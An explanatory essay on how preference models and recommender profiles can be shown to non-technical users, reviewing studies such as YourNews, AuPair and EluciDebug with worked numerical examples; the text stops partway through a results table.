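# Explaining learned preference models to non-technical users

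## What a preference model learns and what a user would need to know about it

A preference model is a computer model that predicts which of several options a person will prefer. Engineers fit it to that person's behaviour or judgments, such as the films they pick, the posts they linger on, or the replies they rate above others. Shops, streaming services and social networks use preference models to decide what to show each customer. A reward function, the rule a robot or other automated agent uses to score outcomes, is also a preference model if engineers have fitted it to people's choices. Companies train chat assistants using a preference model too, but it usually describes raters in general rather than the person typing.

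Much of what such a model holds about a person consists of inferred preferences, which are likes, dislikes and priorities that the system concluded from the person's behaviour and that the person never stated. Some of these inferences are wrong, and lay users (people with no training in machine learning who use a system for its ordinary purpose) seldom see them. Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019) observed in *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems* that users also often have very limited means to correct what a recommender suggests. Researchers who study how to explain preference models to lay users try to give them ways to see the inferences and object to them. Designers turn part of the model into a user profile made up of keywords, topics or sentences, and they often let the user change it.

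Early expert systems could print the chain of rules behind a conclusion, but non-experts often found it hard to follow. *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020) recounts this history and reviews 217 studies of explanation in advice-giving software. It notes that researchers had no clear consensus on what makes an explanation good. The review covers only explanations of particular decisions, such as why a shop suggests a certain camera. A profile describes the person, and one false line in it can distort every later suggestion, so its reader needs to know more than the reason for a single suggestion.

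### From choices to weights

The standard formula for learning from choices goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on comparing things in pairs. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, use it in the form that also underlies much of the training of language models. Each option has a list of features, x. The person has a weight for each feature, w, positive for something she likes and negative for something she dislikes. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives the option's score. The probability that she picks A over B is then

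P(A over B) = σ(w · (x_A − x_B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Because the formula uses only the difference between the options, a choice between two equally sad films does not show whether the person likes sad films. The model learns by searching for weights that make the person's actual choices probable.

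Suppose two films are rated from 0 to 1 on emotional depth and action. Film A has depth 0.8 and action 0.2, film B has depth 0.3 and action 0.7, and the user picks A. A minus B is 0.5 on depth and −0.5 on action. Weights of (2, 0) describe somebody who likes depth and does not care about action. With these weights, A leads by 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the probability of choosing A is 0.73. Weights of (0, −2) describe somebody who dislikes action and does not care about depth. A again leads by (−2) × (−0.5) = 1, so the probability is the same.

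The two descriptions come apart on another pair. Film C has 0.8 on both features and film D has 0.3 on both. The person who likes depth picks C with probability 0.73, and the person who dislikes action picks it with probability 0.27. Nor are these the only candidates. Any weights in which depth exceeds action by 2 account for the original choice equally well:

| Weights (depth, action) | In words | A over B | C over D |
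|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | likes depth | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| (0, −2) | dislikes action | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| (1, −1) | likes depth a little, dislikes action a little | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| (3, 1) | likes both, depth more | 0.73 | 0.88 |

Software has to pick one of these rows. A common method is to penalise large weights, which here selects (1, −1), the row with the smallest sum of squares. This attributes the choice equally to both features. For a user who simply likes depth, the inferred dislike of action is false, and the prediction for films C and D is no better than a coin toss. If she can read the inference and delete "dislikes action a little", the action weight goes to zero, the depth weight has to rise to 2 to account for her choice, and the prediction for C rises to 0.73. Her correction gives the software at least as much information as one more choice would.

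People use background knowledge to handle this kind of ambiguity. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chose Brown University over Penn State. Anyone would guess that the student was drawn to the small classes rather than to the name that comes earlier in the alphabet. The formula doesn't include this knowledge of which differences matter. It also counts habit, impulse and constraint as taste, though they affect choices without quite being preferences.

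### Whether people know their own weights

All this assumes that the user can supply the missing fact. Psychologists have long had reason to doubt that. An influential paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices and make up the reasons afterwards. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested this on the kind of choices recommenders deal with. Each participant made 100 choices, either between two homes to rent or between two films, with nine attributes shown for each option. Participants then reported how much weight they thought they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared those reports with the weights that best fitted the choices.

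The average correlation between reported and fitted weights, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which makes a high correlation easy to achieve. Among people who relied on more than one attribute, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. Other participants, who saw all of somebody's choices and earned money for guessing that person's weights, did clearly worse than the person. So people seem to have some knowledge of their own tastes beyond what an outsider could infer from their choices. A panel of 147 decision scientists had expected an average correlation of only 0.44 for homes.

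The study made accurate reporting easier than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers named the nine attributes for participants and told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, which people rarely do when browsing a streaming service. Even so, some participants did worse than chance, and none of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured predicted which ones. Participants were also less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which mental shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. A user's statement about her own taste is therefore good evidence on average, and better for homes than for films, but a designer would be unwise to let it simply override the evidence from her choices.

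### Numbers without names

The weights in the film example were easy to put into words because the features had names. Early recommenders often used such features, like a film's genre or director or a camera's price, and could show them to the user. Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Explainable Recommendation*, trace how this changed. Collaborative filtering used other people's ratings instead of item descriptions, but still allowed explanations like "users similar to you loved this". In the late 2000s, latent factor models became dominant. They describe every user and every item by a list of numbers that the computer finds by fitting past ratings, and those numbers have no intuitive meaning.

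Models that read text go further in the same direction. The one that Wojtowicz and colleagues use turns each film or moral dilemma into 4,096 numbers, so a person's taste, in raw form, is 4,096 unnamed weights. The ambiguity grows with the length of the list. Twenty choices, the number that each participant made in their experiments, can fix the weights in at most 20 directions and leave at least 4,076 open. Printing the list would help nobody, expert or lay. Somebody, or some method, first has to find preference dimensions in it, that is, named qualities on which options differ and about which a person may care, such as emotional depth in films. (A method that does this automatically is the main contribution of *From Weights to Words*.)

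Once there are names, a designer can show the model in several forms. The person who picked film A might see any of these:

| Form | What appears on the screen |
|---|---|
| Keywords | drama, family, grief |
| Topics | "Serious drama", as one entry in a list of interests |
| Sentences | "You like films with emotional depth." |
| Example behaviour | Film C, ranked above film D |
| Evidence behind the inference | "You chose film A over film B." |

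Keywords take up little room, but a word such as "action" doesn't show whether the person likes it or avoids it, or how strongly. Topics, as in the interest lists on social media, are easy to switch on and off. Sentences can express both whether the person likes something and how strongly. Example behaviour is useful where the words are vague, because the order of films C and D shows the difference between liking depth and disliking action, even to someone who would agree with both sentences. Evidence lets the user object for another reason, since she may remember that her sister was holding the remote control.

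Whichever form a designer picks, an explanation is faithful only if it describes what the model uses, and it can sound right without doing so. Zhang and Chen distinguish recommenders whose own mechanism is readable from those in which a second program composes an explanation after the decision. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, point out that "It is a funny comedy" can help someone decide about a film even if the system picked it from strangers' ratings. The mismatch is harmless for that purpose, but it matters a great deal when the user is supposed to correct the system, because deleting a sentence that has no connection to the model's weights doesn't change the recommendations.

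Chat assistants add a complication because they hold two kinds of material about a person. A saved memory is a note about the user that the assistant stores and reuses in later conversations. An unstated inference is a conclusion that goes beyond anything the user said. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) describe these inferences as two hops from the conversation. In their example, Alice asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. The first hop can extract and keep the fact that she asked for this help. In the second, a language model can combine that fact with general knowledge about workplaces to infer things about her job, her health and her relationship with her manager, none of which she mentioned. Users can check a saved memory against what they remember typing, but to check an inference they also need to see how the assistant reached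 it. Monteiro and colleagues built their display so that each inference links back to the messages behind it.

A page of saved memories can thus be complete and accurate while leaving out most of what the system could conclude. Likewise, in the film example, "chose film A over film B" is a record from which the system could infer "dislikes action".

### What a correction has to get through

A profile can improve the model only if the user understands a statement in it, notices that the statement is wrong and changes it, and the system then acts on the change. Each step should be measured separately, because a design can do well at one and fail at the next.

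Understanding concerns the user's mental model, her idea of how the system reaches its results. The direct way to test it is to ask her to predict what the system will do. After reading "You like films with emotional depth", she should be able to tell which of films C and D the system would offer her and, ideally, what it would do if that line were removed. Asking whether the line was clear is a much weaker test, because people can find a sentence clear and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

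A researcher can measure whether users notice errors by counting how many false statements they flag and how many true ones they flag by mistake. Both counts are necessary because a user who flags everything catches every error. It is hard to establish which statements are false. A researcher can plant false statements or give participants an invented taste to act out. With people's real tastes, the only independent check is what they later choose, which is noisy.

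Changing the statement is often harder than it sounds. Tintarev and Masthoff list seven aims that explanations can serve, and they separate transparency (explaining how the system works) from scrutability (allowing users to tell the system it is wrong). A page can be transparent without being scrutable. Scrutability can be measured by how many of the people who object to a line find the control, how many finish the edit, how long it takes them, and whether the available options let them express what they meant. For example, a user who likes action in small doses has no good way to say so if the page offers only "keep" and "remove".

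Comparing the system's output before and after a user's correction shows whether the system acts on it. A correction that measurably changes what the system does afterwards is called a consequential edit. Such an edit does not necessarily improve the model, so to see whether the corrections helped, researchers compare the model's held-out accuracy with and without them. Held-out accuracy is the share of a person's choices that the model predicts correctly among those it was not fitted on. To measure it, researchers usually set one choice aside, fit the model to the rest, predict the missing choice, and repeat this for every choice.

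Held-out accuracy can differ from endorsement, which is the user's own judgment that a profile or prediction is right. In a film experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues, participants kept or removed inferences the model proposed about them. They preferred the resulting profiles, but the edits did not measurably improve predictions of their choices. It is not obvious which measure should take priority, because held-out accuracy gives full credit for predicting an impulse or bad habit that the user might sincerely disown, while endorsement gives credit for a flattering portrait. If a study reports only one of these measures, readers cannot tell whether the model improved or the user merely liked the profile better.

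Users also change their profiles for reasons other than accuracy. Monteiro and colleagues found two separate wishes among the ChatGPT users they interviewed. A correction changes an inferred preference that the user thinks is wrong, while a restriction limits who may use an inference, or for what, whether or not it is true. A user may agree that she "likes films about divorce" and still not want an advertiser to have that information. Held-out accuracy is the wrong measure for a restriction, because blocking a true inference can be expected to make predictions worse, and the user has accepted that. A restriction should be judged by whether the people and programs she excluded actually stop using the information. A lone "delete" button doesn't distinguish restrictions from corrections, so a system that treats every deletion as a correction will wrongly infer that she dislikes films about divorce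 when she only wanted to keep her preference private.

### Why satisfaction is a poor substitute

Many studies have asked users a simpler question, whether they were satisfied. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) lists interviews and self-report as the methods for measuring user satisfaction. These answers are easy to collect, and satisfaction affects whether anybody will use a feature. But a user may also give a high rating to a sentence she misreads, a false statement that flatters her, or an editing page whose edits have no effect.

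*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) provides some direct evidence for the gap. It compared actionable explanations with placebic ones, which have the form of an explanation but carry no useful information, in a task about optimising Social Security benefits. Users' satisfaction correlated only weakly with their scores on tests of the material, and they reported being satisfied with the placebic explanations. The participants were novices in the subject, and according to the paper, the findings should apply most strongly to teaching software. People reading about their own taste in films already know something about the subject, so the gap may be smaller for them, but it is unlikely to disappear.

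An older test came closer to measuring what an explanation achieves. In 2005, Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney used a book recommender called LIBRA to have people rate an item from its explanation alone, then rate it again after trying it or doing something that approximated trying it. If the two ratings agreed, the explanation had given the person an accurate idea of the item. If the first rating was higher, the explanation had oversold it. People surveyed before reading the book would probably have reported more satisfaction with an explanation that oversold it.

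Tintarev and Masthoff used this test in four studies of films and cameras, varying whether the explanation mentioned features the user cared about. They expected this tailoring to help people judge the items. It made their judgments worse, though it may have made them more satisfied. Users' approval of a personalised explanation is therefore not proof that it informs them.

However, Bilgic and Mooney's procedure checks only the user's opinion of the item, not the system's model of the user. A good description can help someone judge a comedy accurately even if the model that recommended it wrongly lists her as hating drama. Finding that error requires showing her the entry about drama, then checking what the system does after she removes it.

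## Editable news profiles, where users' corrections could make results worse

By the mid-1990s, Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, was building user models that people could inspect. She called a model scrutable if its user could examine it and change it. Kay wanted people to see what a program had recorded about them and why, correct its mistakes, and keep control of their own data. Only some of these aims concern accuracy, so a person may have a good claim to see and change her profile even if her changes make the recommendations worse.

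Teaching software was early to adopt open user models, which in that field record what a student knows. *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) credits these models with several benefits. The researchers found almost no studies of open profiles in news and search software, where the model records a user's interests instead.

News filters of the period were far simpler than today's recommenders, and their models were easy to show. A filter built a person's profile by picking out the words that stood out in the articles they had read and giving each word a weight. It put new articles at the top if they shared many heavily weighted words with the profile. Showing users the keywords therefore showed them the model itself, and if a user deleted a keyword, the filter stopped using it.

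### Good profiles and bad ones

When Ahn and colleagues began their work, they knew of one earlier study of editable news profiles, Wærn's *User Involvement in Automatic Filtering* (2004). They reported that users' changes in that study could improve an incomplete or bad profile but typically harmed a good one. This makes sense, since most possible changes to a nearly right profile would make it worse.

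In *Can readers understand their profiles*, Rudström and Waern (2005) distinguished between writing a first profile and changing one that the system had already learned (Waern is the same researcher, under another spelling). Filters that started from a reader's own description performed better, and they kept an advantage even after training on the reader's feedback. Changing a learned profile brought no improvement, which is a milder result than harm. Readers' ratings of profiles did not correlate with how well those profiles filtered. Readers could evidently say what they wanted to read about, much as Morris and colleagues later found with homes and films, but they had trouble repairing a list that a program had composed.

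Wærn's participants had to wait for the next batch of news to see the effect of an edit. Ahn and colleagues suspected this delay was the problem and built YourNews to remove it. YourNews collected articles from 62 news feeds, sorted them into eight topics and kept separate profiles for each. A profile held the 100 highest-weighted words from the articles the user had opened. A word got a high weight if it appeared often in those articles and rarely elsewhere.

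The keywords appeared beside the news, with the more important ones in larger type. Users could click a keyword to strike it out, click again to restore it, or type in their own, and the ranking changed immediately. Hovering over a headline showed that article's keywords, so users could in principle work out which stories an edit would move.

### How one keyword moves an article

To score an article, the filter multiplies each keyword's weight in the profile by its weight in the article and adds up the results. Suppose a user is following outbreaks of food poisoning. The numbers here are invented for illustration:

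| Keyword | Weight in profile | Article A: outbreak traced to a California spinach farm | Article B: spinach recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| spinach | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| outbreak | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| california | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 |
| food | none | 0 | 0.5 |

Article A scores 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72. Article B scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the outbreak comes first, as it should. (YourNews used a cosine, which divides the sum by the lengths of the two lists of weights. If the two articles' lists are equally long, the order stays the same.)

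Now the user notices "california" in her profile. She has no interest in California, so she deletes it. Article A loses 0.28 and falls to 0.44, below article B, which stays at 0.48, so the recipes move to the top. The keyword was in her profile because the outbreak reports she had been reading kept mentioning California, not because she liked the place.

Suppose she leaves "california" alone and adds "food" instead, with a weight of 0.6. Article B gains 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and rises to 0.78. Article A, which contains "spinach" but not "food", stays at 0.72. The recipes rank first again, even though "food" describes her interest well.

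In the earlier film example, deleting a false inference improved the model because the software then refitted the remaining weight to the user's actual choice. YourNews left the deleted word out of the comparison but did not work out what else must be true if the deletion was right. A real profile of 100 keywords would usually change less after one edit than this small one does. A modern recommender that reads whole texts could also probably tell a recipe from an outbreak report.

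### What ten students did with their profiles

Ahn and colleagues recruited ten graduate students of information science to act as analysts collecting news for a report. The two topics were a series of school shootings in the United States and contaminated food, and none of the students had a particular interest in either. Each student worked on one topic with the editable profile and on the other with a version that learned in the same way but hid the profile. The students worked in two sessions on separate days, with 15 minutes for each topic, and the second session added nine days of newer articles.

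The researchers measured precision, the share of the top-ranked articles that were relevant to the assigned subject. Three annotators had judged the relevance of all 456 articles that any student saw. In the second session, the version with the hidden profile averaged above 0.9. The editable version did clearly worse, and the researchers report the difference as statistically significant. Their figures for each student's top 20 recommendations in the editable version average about 0.71:

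| Subject | Keywords added | Keywords removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated food | 3 | 0 | 0.750 |
| Contaminated food | 6 | 0 | 0.673 |
| Contaminated food | 4 | 5 | 0.610 |
| Contaminated food | 6 | 0 | 0.607 |
| Contaminated food | 1 | 4 | 0.516 |
| School shootings | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| School shootings | 0 | 0 | 0.943 |
| School shootings | 2 | 1 | 0.900 |
| School shootings | 3 | 4 | 0.838 |
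| School shootings | 1 | 15 | 0.304 |

For school shootings, precision falls steadily as the number of edits rises, and a straight line accounts for 94% of the variation, compared with only 16% for contaminated food. When Ahn and colleagues tried counting removals more heavily than additions, the lines fitted best with one removal counted as four additions. The researchers took this as some evidence that removals did about four times as much harm.

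I don't think designers should rely on that ratio, because it comes from ten people, and one student made 15 of the 29 removals.

Without that student, the slope for school shootings also falls from about four percentage points of precision lost per edit to about two. It is also unclear whether editing lowered precision, because students who were getting poor recommendations had more reason to edit. The comparison between the two versions is less open to this problem because the researchers assigned them at random. The student with the 15 removals had a precision of 0.95 on the other subject, with the hidden profile.

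The students' own reports were also worse with the editable profile. Of the items they collected, 75% were relevant, compared with 87% with the hidden profile. In *NewsMe*, Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky (2007) studied another news system with an editable profile and also advised caution, but the two studies share an author, so they are not fully independent.

### Why the edits did harm

Ahn and colleagues thought it most likely that the students could not tell good recommendations from bad ones. If so, seeing the effect of an edit immediately would not help them. Consistent with this, students reported equal confidence in both versions' ability to find useful information, and rated their overall experience of the editable version slightly but not significantly higher. Rudström and Waern's finding that ratings did not track filtering quality is also consistent with this explanation.

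This evidence concerns whole profiles and whole lists of articles. Nobody asked the students to predict what deleting a particular keyword would do, which would have tested their mental models directly. The closest evidence comes from interviews, in which many said they had expected adding and removing words to change the recommendations more than it did. Deleting "spinach" only sets its weight to zero and doesn't count against spinach stories, so they can still score well on "outbreak" and dozens of other words.

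The interviews also suggest that some students edited their profiles to suit their immediate task. By the second session they wanted new facts, but the top of the list kept repeating stories they already knew. Ahn and colleagues suspected that some edits were attempts to push those stories down. The annotators judged relevance without considering whether the student had already read the article, so such an edit would be scored as harmful even if it did what the student wanted.

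The removal of repeats cannot explain everything, however. The researchers divided each subject into about nine main events and counted how many each report covered. If the edits had mostly removed repeats, students with the editable profile should have found more events. They found fewer, covering 60% against 75% for contaminated food and 71% against 78% for school shootings.

Research on search engines makes the short-term explanation more plausible. Ahn and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Jürgen Koenemann and Nicholas Belkin in which people did 15% better when they could see and change the terms that a system added to their query. A query lasts only as long as the task, so editing it to suit that task does not harm later results, whereas an edit to a profile carries over to later tasks. Kangasrääsiö, Chen and colleagues note in *Interactive Modeling of Concept Drift and Errors in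 Relevance Feedback* that people exploring an unfamiliar subject are often unsure whether their feedback is correct, and that what they are looking for can change as they learn. Both problems could have affected the YourNews students, who had no prior interest in their subjects.

Single words may also be the wrong unit for a profile. "Spinach" matches articles about outbreaks and recipes equally well, and the words that best separate one set of documents from another may mean little to readers. Pazzani's *Representation of Electronic Mail Filtering Profiles* shows learned rules for sorting email that depend on words such as "our" and "internet". The YourNews students said that seeing the keywords behind each article was more useful than seeing their whole profile, perhaps because a headline gave the words some context. But neither Ahn and colleagues nor Rudström and Waern compared keywords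 with another unit, so their data cannot show whether single words were the problem. The data give most support to the view that users could not judge the results of their edits, and some support to the view that they were editing to suit their interests at the moment.

### From a keyword list to a map

In a later dissertation, Ahn considered that keywords might be at fault, and added named entities, such as people, places and organisations, to the profile. Ahn also replaced the list with a map based on an existing program called VIBE. Documents appear as points, nearer to the reference points they have most in common with. When the user moves a reference point, the documents move with it.

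Ahn, Brusilovsky and Shuguang Han returned to the question in 2015 with a paper on personalised search that combined a visual display with a profile made of concepts. Their user study suggested that opening such a profile to searchers could help them. This narrows the 2007 finding, since opening a profile to its user need not do harm. The study does not show that people can safely edit a plain list of keywords. The newer system also changed the display, the profile's units and the task together, so its better result cannot be credited to any one of these changes.

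## How much detail helps: experiments with a music recommender and a message sorter

The students who used YourNews could see every keyword in their profiles, but many seem to have misjudged what an edit would do. An explanation of how the program turned keywords into a ranking might have helped them. But explanations take time to read, and most people who open a news page or a radio app don't want to study machine learning. Between 2012 and 2015, Todd Kulesza of Oregon State University and his colleagues ran three experiments on how much lay users need to know before they can correct a system that learns from them.

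### Fifteen extra minutes on how a radio station works

In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues gave 62 people an internet radio service called AuPair to use for five days. Users started a station by naming an artist, and AuPair played music by similar artists from a library of more than 36,000 songs. They could then rate a song, say that it was too mellow, ask for more garage rock, or ban a whole decade.

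Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to a further 15 minutes on how AuPair chose its songs. This group learned, for example, that AuPair compared artists by the words people used to describe them, giving more weight to distinctive words, and that it gathered those words from music charts and websites. This was useful to know because "Merseybeat", which fits few artists, steers a station more precisely than "oldies", which fits many.

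To measure participants' mental models, the researchers asked six questions of the form "you want more music by artists similar to the Beatles; which of these four actions would work best?" They scored each answer +1 if right and −1 if wrong, then multiplied it by the participant's confidence on a scale from 1 to 4. Total scores could range from −24 to +24.

Judging from the reported test statistics, the extra lesson put the taught group ahead by about 0.8 standard deviations right after the tutorial and nearly 1 after five days, which researchers usually count as a large gap. Using AuPair taught people little, since neither group's average score changed significantly over the five days. But the untaught group's confidence that they understood AuPair rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, about level with the taught group's 5.3. Users left to work out a recommender for themselves may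 therefore become confident in a wrong explanation.

It is less clear that understanding helped people adjust their stations. Kulesza and colleagues reasoned that only the listener can judge whether a station suits her, so they asked whether she was satisfied with the playlists and whether the effort had been worthwhile. Both answers measure endorsement, and the study had no measure of held-out accuracy. The taught listeners were not detectably more satisfied than the others, and a listener's final score did not predict her satisfaction either. The researchers found some relationships when they looked at how much each person's score had changed between the first day and the fifth:

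| Measure compared with improvement in understanding | Strength | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Found the effort worthwhile | R² = 0.07 | 0.041 |
| Satisfied with the playlists | R² = 0.06 | 0.053 |
| Number of adjustments and checks, taught group | r = 0.39 | 0.031 |
| Number of adjustments and checks, untaught group | r = 0.01 | 0.952 |
| Time spent using AuPair | r = −0.27 | 0.032 |

R² is the share of the variation in one measure that another accounts for, so improved understanding accounted for about 7% of the differences in whether people found the effort worthwhile. The link with satisfaction just missed the usual threshold of p = 0.05, although the paper's abstract describes it as significant. The researchers ran nine such tests, and with that many, a few results just under the threshold are weak evidence. AuPair's small library may have hidden some benefit. It covered about 5,300 artists,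 while Pandora, a commercial rival, had over 80,000, so even a listener who steered her station perfectly might not have heard what she wanted.

The lesson did not seem to overwhelm anyone. The taught group reported no more mental effort than the untaught group, and 22 of its 30 members gained confidence in using computers, compared with 16 of the 32 in the untaught group. The paper tests the taught group's figure against an even split, but comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.06. When asked to describe AuPair, people in the untaught group used complaints such as "confusing" and "overwhelming", while the taught group was more likely to call it "simplistic" or "annoying".

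### Why designers keep explanations short

Pandora explained each song choice in a single sentence. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) describes this simplicity as the usual approach in commercial products and gives reasons for it. According to the attention investment model, people read an explanation that takes effort only if they expect the benefit to outweigh the time and the risk of getting nothing from it. An earlier experiment by Rosson and colleagues found that programmers understood unfamiliar programs up to about a hundred times faster with short explanations and a chance to try things out than with traditional instruction. Trying things out may have helped as much as the brevity.

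Menaka Narayanan and colleagues tested complexity more directly in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018). They gave people an input, an output and an explanation, and asked whether the output followed from the other two. More complex explanations could take longer to check, but this depended heavily on the kind of complexity, so length alone is a crude guide to how hard an explanation is to use.

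Detail can also reduce trust. René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) tested three levels of transparency in an online course where students graded each other's work and software adjusted the grades. Students who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they got an explanation of how it worked. Giving them still more information reduced their trust again. The level of transparency did not affect trust among students who got the grade they expected.

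The two experiments are reasonable evidence that long explanations are slow to use and sometimes unwelcome. They are weaker evidence for short profiles, because participants didn't have to find and fix a false statement about themselves in either experiment. Lower trust may also be the right response if the details reveal a questionable procedure.

### True statements and missing ones

In their 2013 study, Kulesza and colleagues distinguished two aspects of detail, soundness and completeness. Soundness is the extent to which each statement in an explanation is true of the system. Completeness is the extent to which the explanation covers the whole system. A designer can simplify an explanation by reducing either one.

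The film recommender described earlier learned a weight of 1 for emotional depth and −1 for action. "You like films with emotional depth" is a sound but incomplete explanation of that model. Someone who reads only this sentence will expect the system to rank film C, which has more depth and more action, above film D. The model rates them equally because C's extra action, which the explanation doesn't mention, cancels out its extra depth. "Emotional depth is all you care about" would be unsound and would lead the reader to the same wrong prediction.

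The researchers tried different combinations of the two qualities on 17 people, none with a background in computer science. Each participant named five artists. A prototype searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for 15 people with similar taste, and picked further artists those people had listened to. It then chose songs by those artists using 100 decision trees, which are branching sets of questions about features such as tempo and loudness. Each tree voted on whether the participant would like each song.

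Participants listened to up to eight recommendations with explanations on paper in front of them, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the system had picked it. Everyone had a list of the song features that the system could use. The other sheets differed between groups:

| Soundness | Completeness | Reason given for the song | Similar listeners shown | Extra information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
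| High | High | Four of the 100 trees | 15 | System's confidence, overview chart |
| Medium | Medium | One tree imitating all 100 | 10 | System's confidence |
| High | Low | Four of the 100 trees | 5 | None |
| Low | High | One feature, such as danceability | 15 | System's confidence, overview chart |

People with the fullest version got three of the four best scores for understanding, while most of those with the medium version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium version to offer the best balance and the fullest version to overload people. Scores depended on how many correct and incorrect things a participant said about the system, and the best was 8.4 out of 10.

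Completeness seemed to help most. People in the two groups with high completeness named an average of 5.5 features the system used and 4.6 it didn't, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 in the other groups. Some additions were more useful than others. Half of the participants who correctly described how the system chose artists referred to the overview chart, while only two people mentioned the system's confidence in a song, once each.

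Participants found highly sound explanations harder to follow. People who saw four real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often as the others, 7.0 times each compared with 3.3. They also looked at the overview chart less often than the group with the one-feature explanation, an average of 0.8 times each compared with 1.4. The researchers suspected that the trees took up their attention, but only one of the two groups with trees had the chart, which may explain some of the difference. The other group saw the trees without a complete explanation and had some of the worst understanding.

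But oversimplifying reduced trust. The three lowest trust ratings all came from people with the one-feature explanation. One of them couldn't understand why the sheets gave only loudness as a reason, never energy or anything else. She was right to be suspicious, since the real system used several features. However, these participants did not identify the fault precisely, because they rated their explanations as incomplete as well as inaccurate, although they had the most complete set on offer.

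If users find a full explanation too much trouble, Kulesza and colleagues advise designers to give up some soundness but keep the completeness. People with the one-feature version found the explanations worth the effort, more so than any other group. The advice is riskier for a profile that people can edit, because deleting an unsound line may have no effect.

Even with the fullest explanation, people filled gaps with guesses. Every participant at some point assumed that the system used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One participant had read the complete list of features several times and still asked whether the computer used the lyrics. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) treats such unstated conclusions as a general problem and proposes pairing explanations so that they compensate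 for each other.

The 2013 results are suggestive at best. Each version had only four or five readers, and the researchers presented the study as qualitative, without testing whether the differences could be due to chance. Participants also could not change the recommender, so the study cannot show whether better understanding leads to better corrections.

### A message sorter that shows its words

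The third experiment did let people make changes. For *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues built EluciDebug, a program that looks like email software and sorts messages into two folders. They called their approach explanatory debugging because the system explains its prediction and the user then corrects the explanation.

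EluciDebug predicts a folder for every message and shows how confident it is. When the user opens a message, she sees the words that led to the prediction, coloured by folder, with more influential words in larger type. A chart shows how many messages each folder holds, since the sorter favours fuller folders. Another panel lists every word the sorter uses, with a bar for its importance to each folder. The user can add a word, remove one, or drag a bar up or down, and the sorter recalculates at once. Arrows mark where its confidence rose or fell, and a grey background marks messages that have switched folders. She can undo as many changes as she wants.

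EluciDebug uses a method called naive Bayes, which is simple enough to explain almost in full. It scores each folder by multiplying the folder's share of all filed messages by the probability of each word in the new message, given that folder:

score(folder) = P(folder) × P(word 1 | folder) × P(word 2 | folder) × …

The sorter calculates a word's probability in a folder by dividing the number of times the word occurs there by the total occurrences of all the words the sorter uses. To prevent probabilities of zero, it adds one imaginary occurrence of each word to each folder. When the user drags a word's bar upwards, she adds more imaginary occurrences of that word.

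Suppose that the sorter uses ten words, that its hockey and baseball folders hold five messages each, and that the ten words occur 20 times in each folder. (These numbers are invented.) With the imaginary occurrences, both totals are 30. A new message contains "tickets" and "rink":

| Word | In hockey messages | In baseball messages | P(word given hockey) | P(word given baseball) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
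| tickets | 1 | 5 | 2/30 | 6/30 |
| rink | 1 | 0 | 2/30 | 1/30 |

The folders are the same size, so only the words affect the result. Hockey gets 2 × 2 = 4 and baseball gets 6 × 1 = 6, both divided by 900. The sorter gives baseball a 60% probability because a few baseball messages happened to mention tickets.

The user knows that "rink" suggests hockey, so she drags the word's hockey bar up until it has seven imaginary occurrences instead of one. The probability of "rink" under hockey becomes 8/36, and that of "tickets" falls slightly to 2/36 because the hockey total has grown. The sorter now gives hockey a probability of 65%. Removing "tickets" would also have worked, raising hockey to 63%. Without word controls, she could only have filed the message under hockey and hoped that the sorter would learn correctly from it.

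As the user files more messages, the count of real occurrences grows and would gradually outweigh her change, so EluciDebug increases the imaginary occurrences in proportion. This follows from one of the paper's design principles, that a system should always honour the user's feedback, because people stop giving feedback when a system appears to ignore them.

### What the message sorter's users achieved

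The researchers tested EluciDebug on 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used the full version. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls, in which they could only file messages under the right topic. Everyone had 30 minutes to make the sorter as accurate as possible, starting with ten filed messages and 1,185 unfiled ones about hockey or baseball.

The researchers measured accuracy by F1, a score from 0 to 1. It combines the share of messages placed in a folder that belong there and the share of messages belonging in that folder that the sorter found.

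| Average result | Words shown and editable | Filing messages only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages filed by the user | 47 | 182 |
| F1 of the sorter in use | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 after retraining on all words in the filed messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
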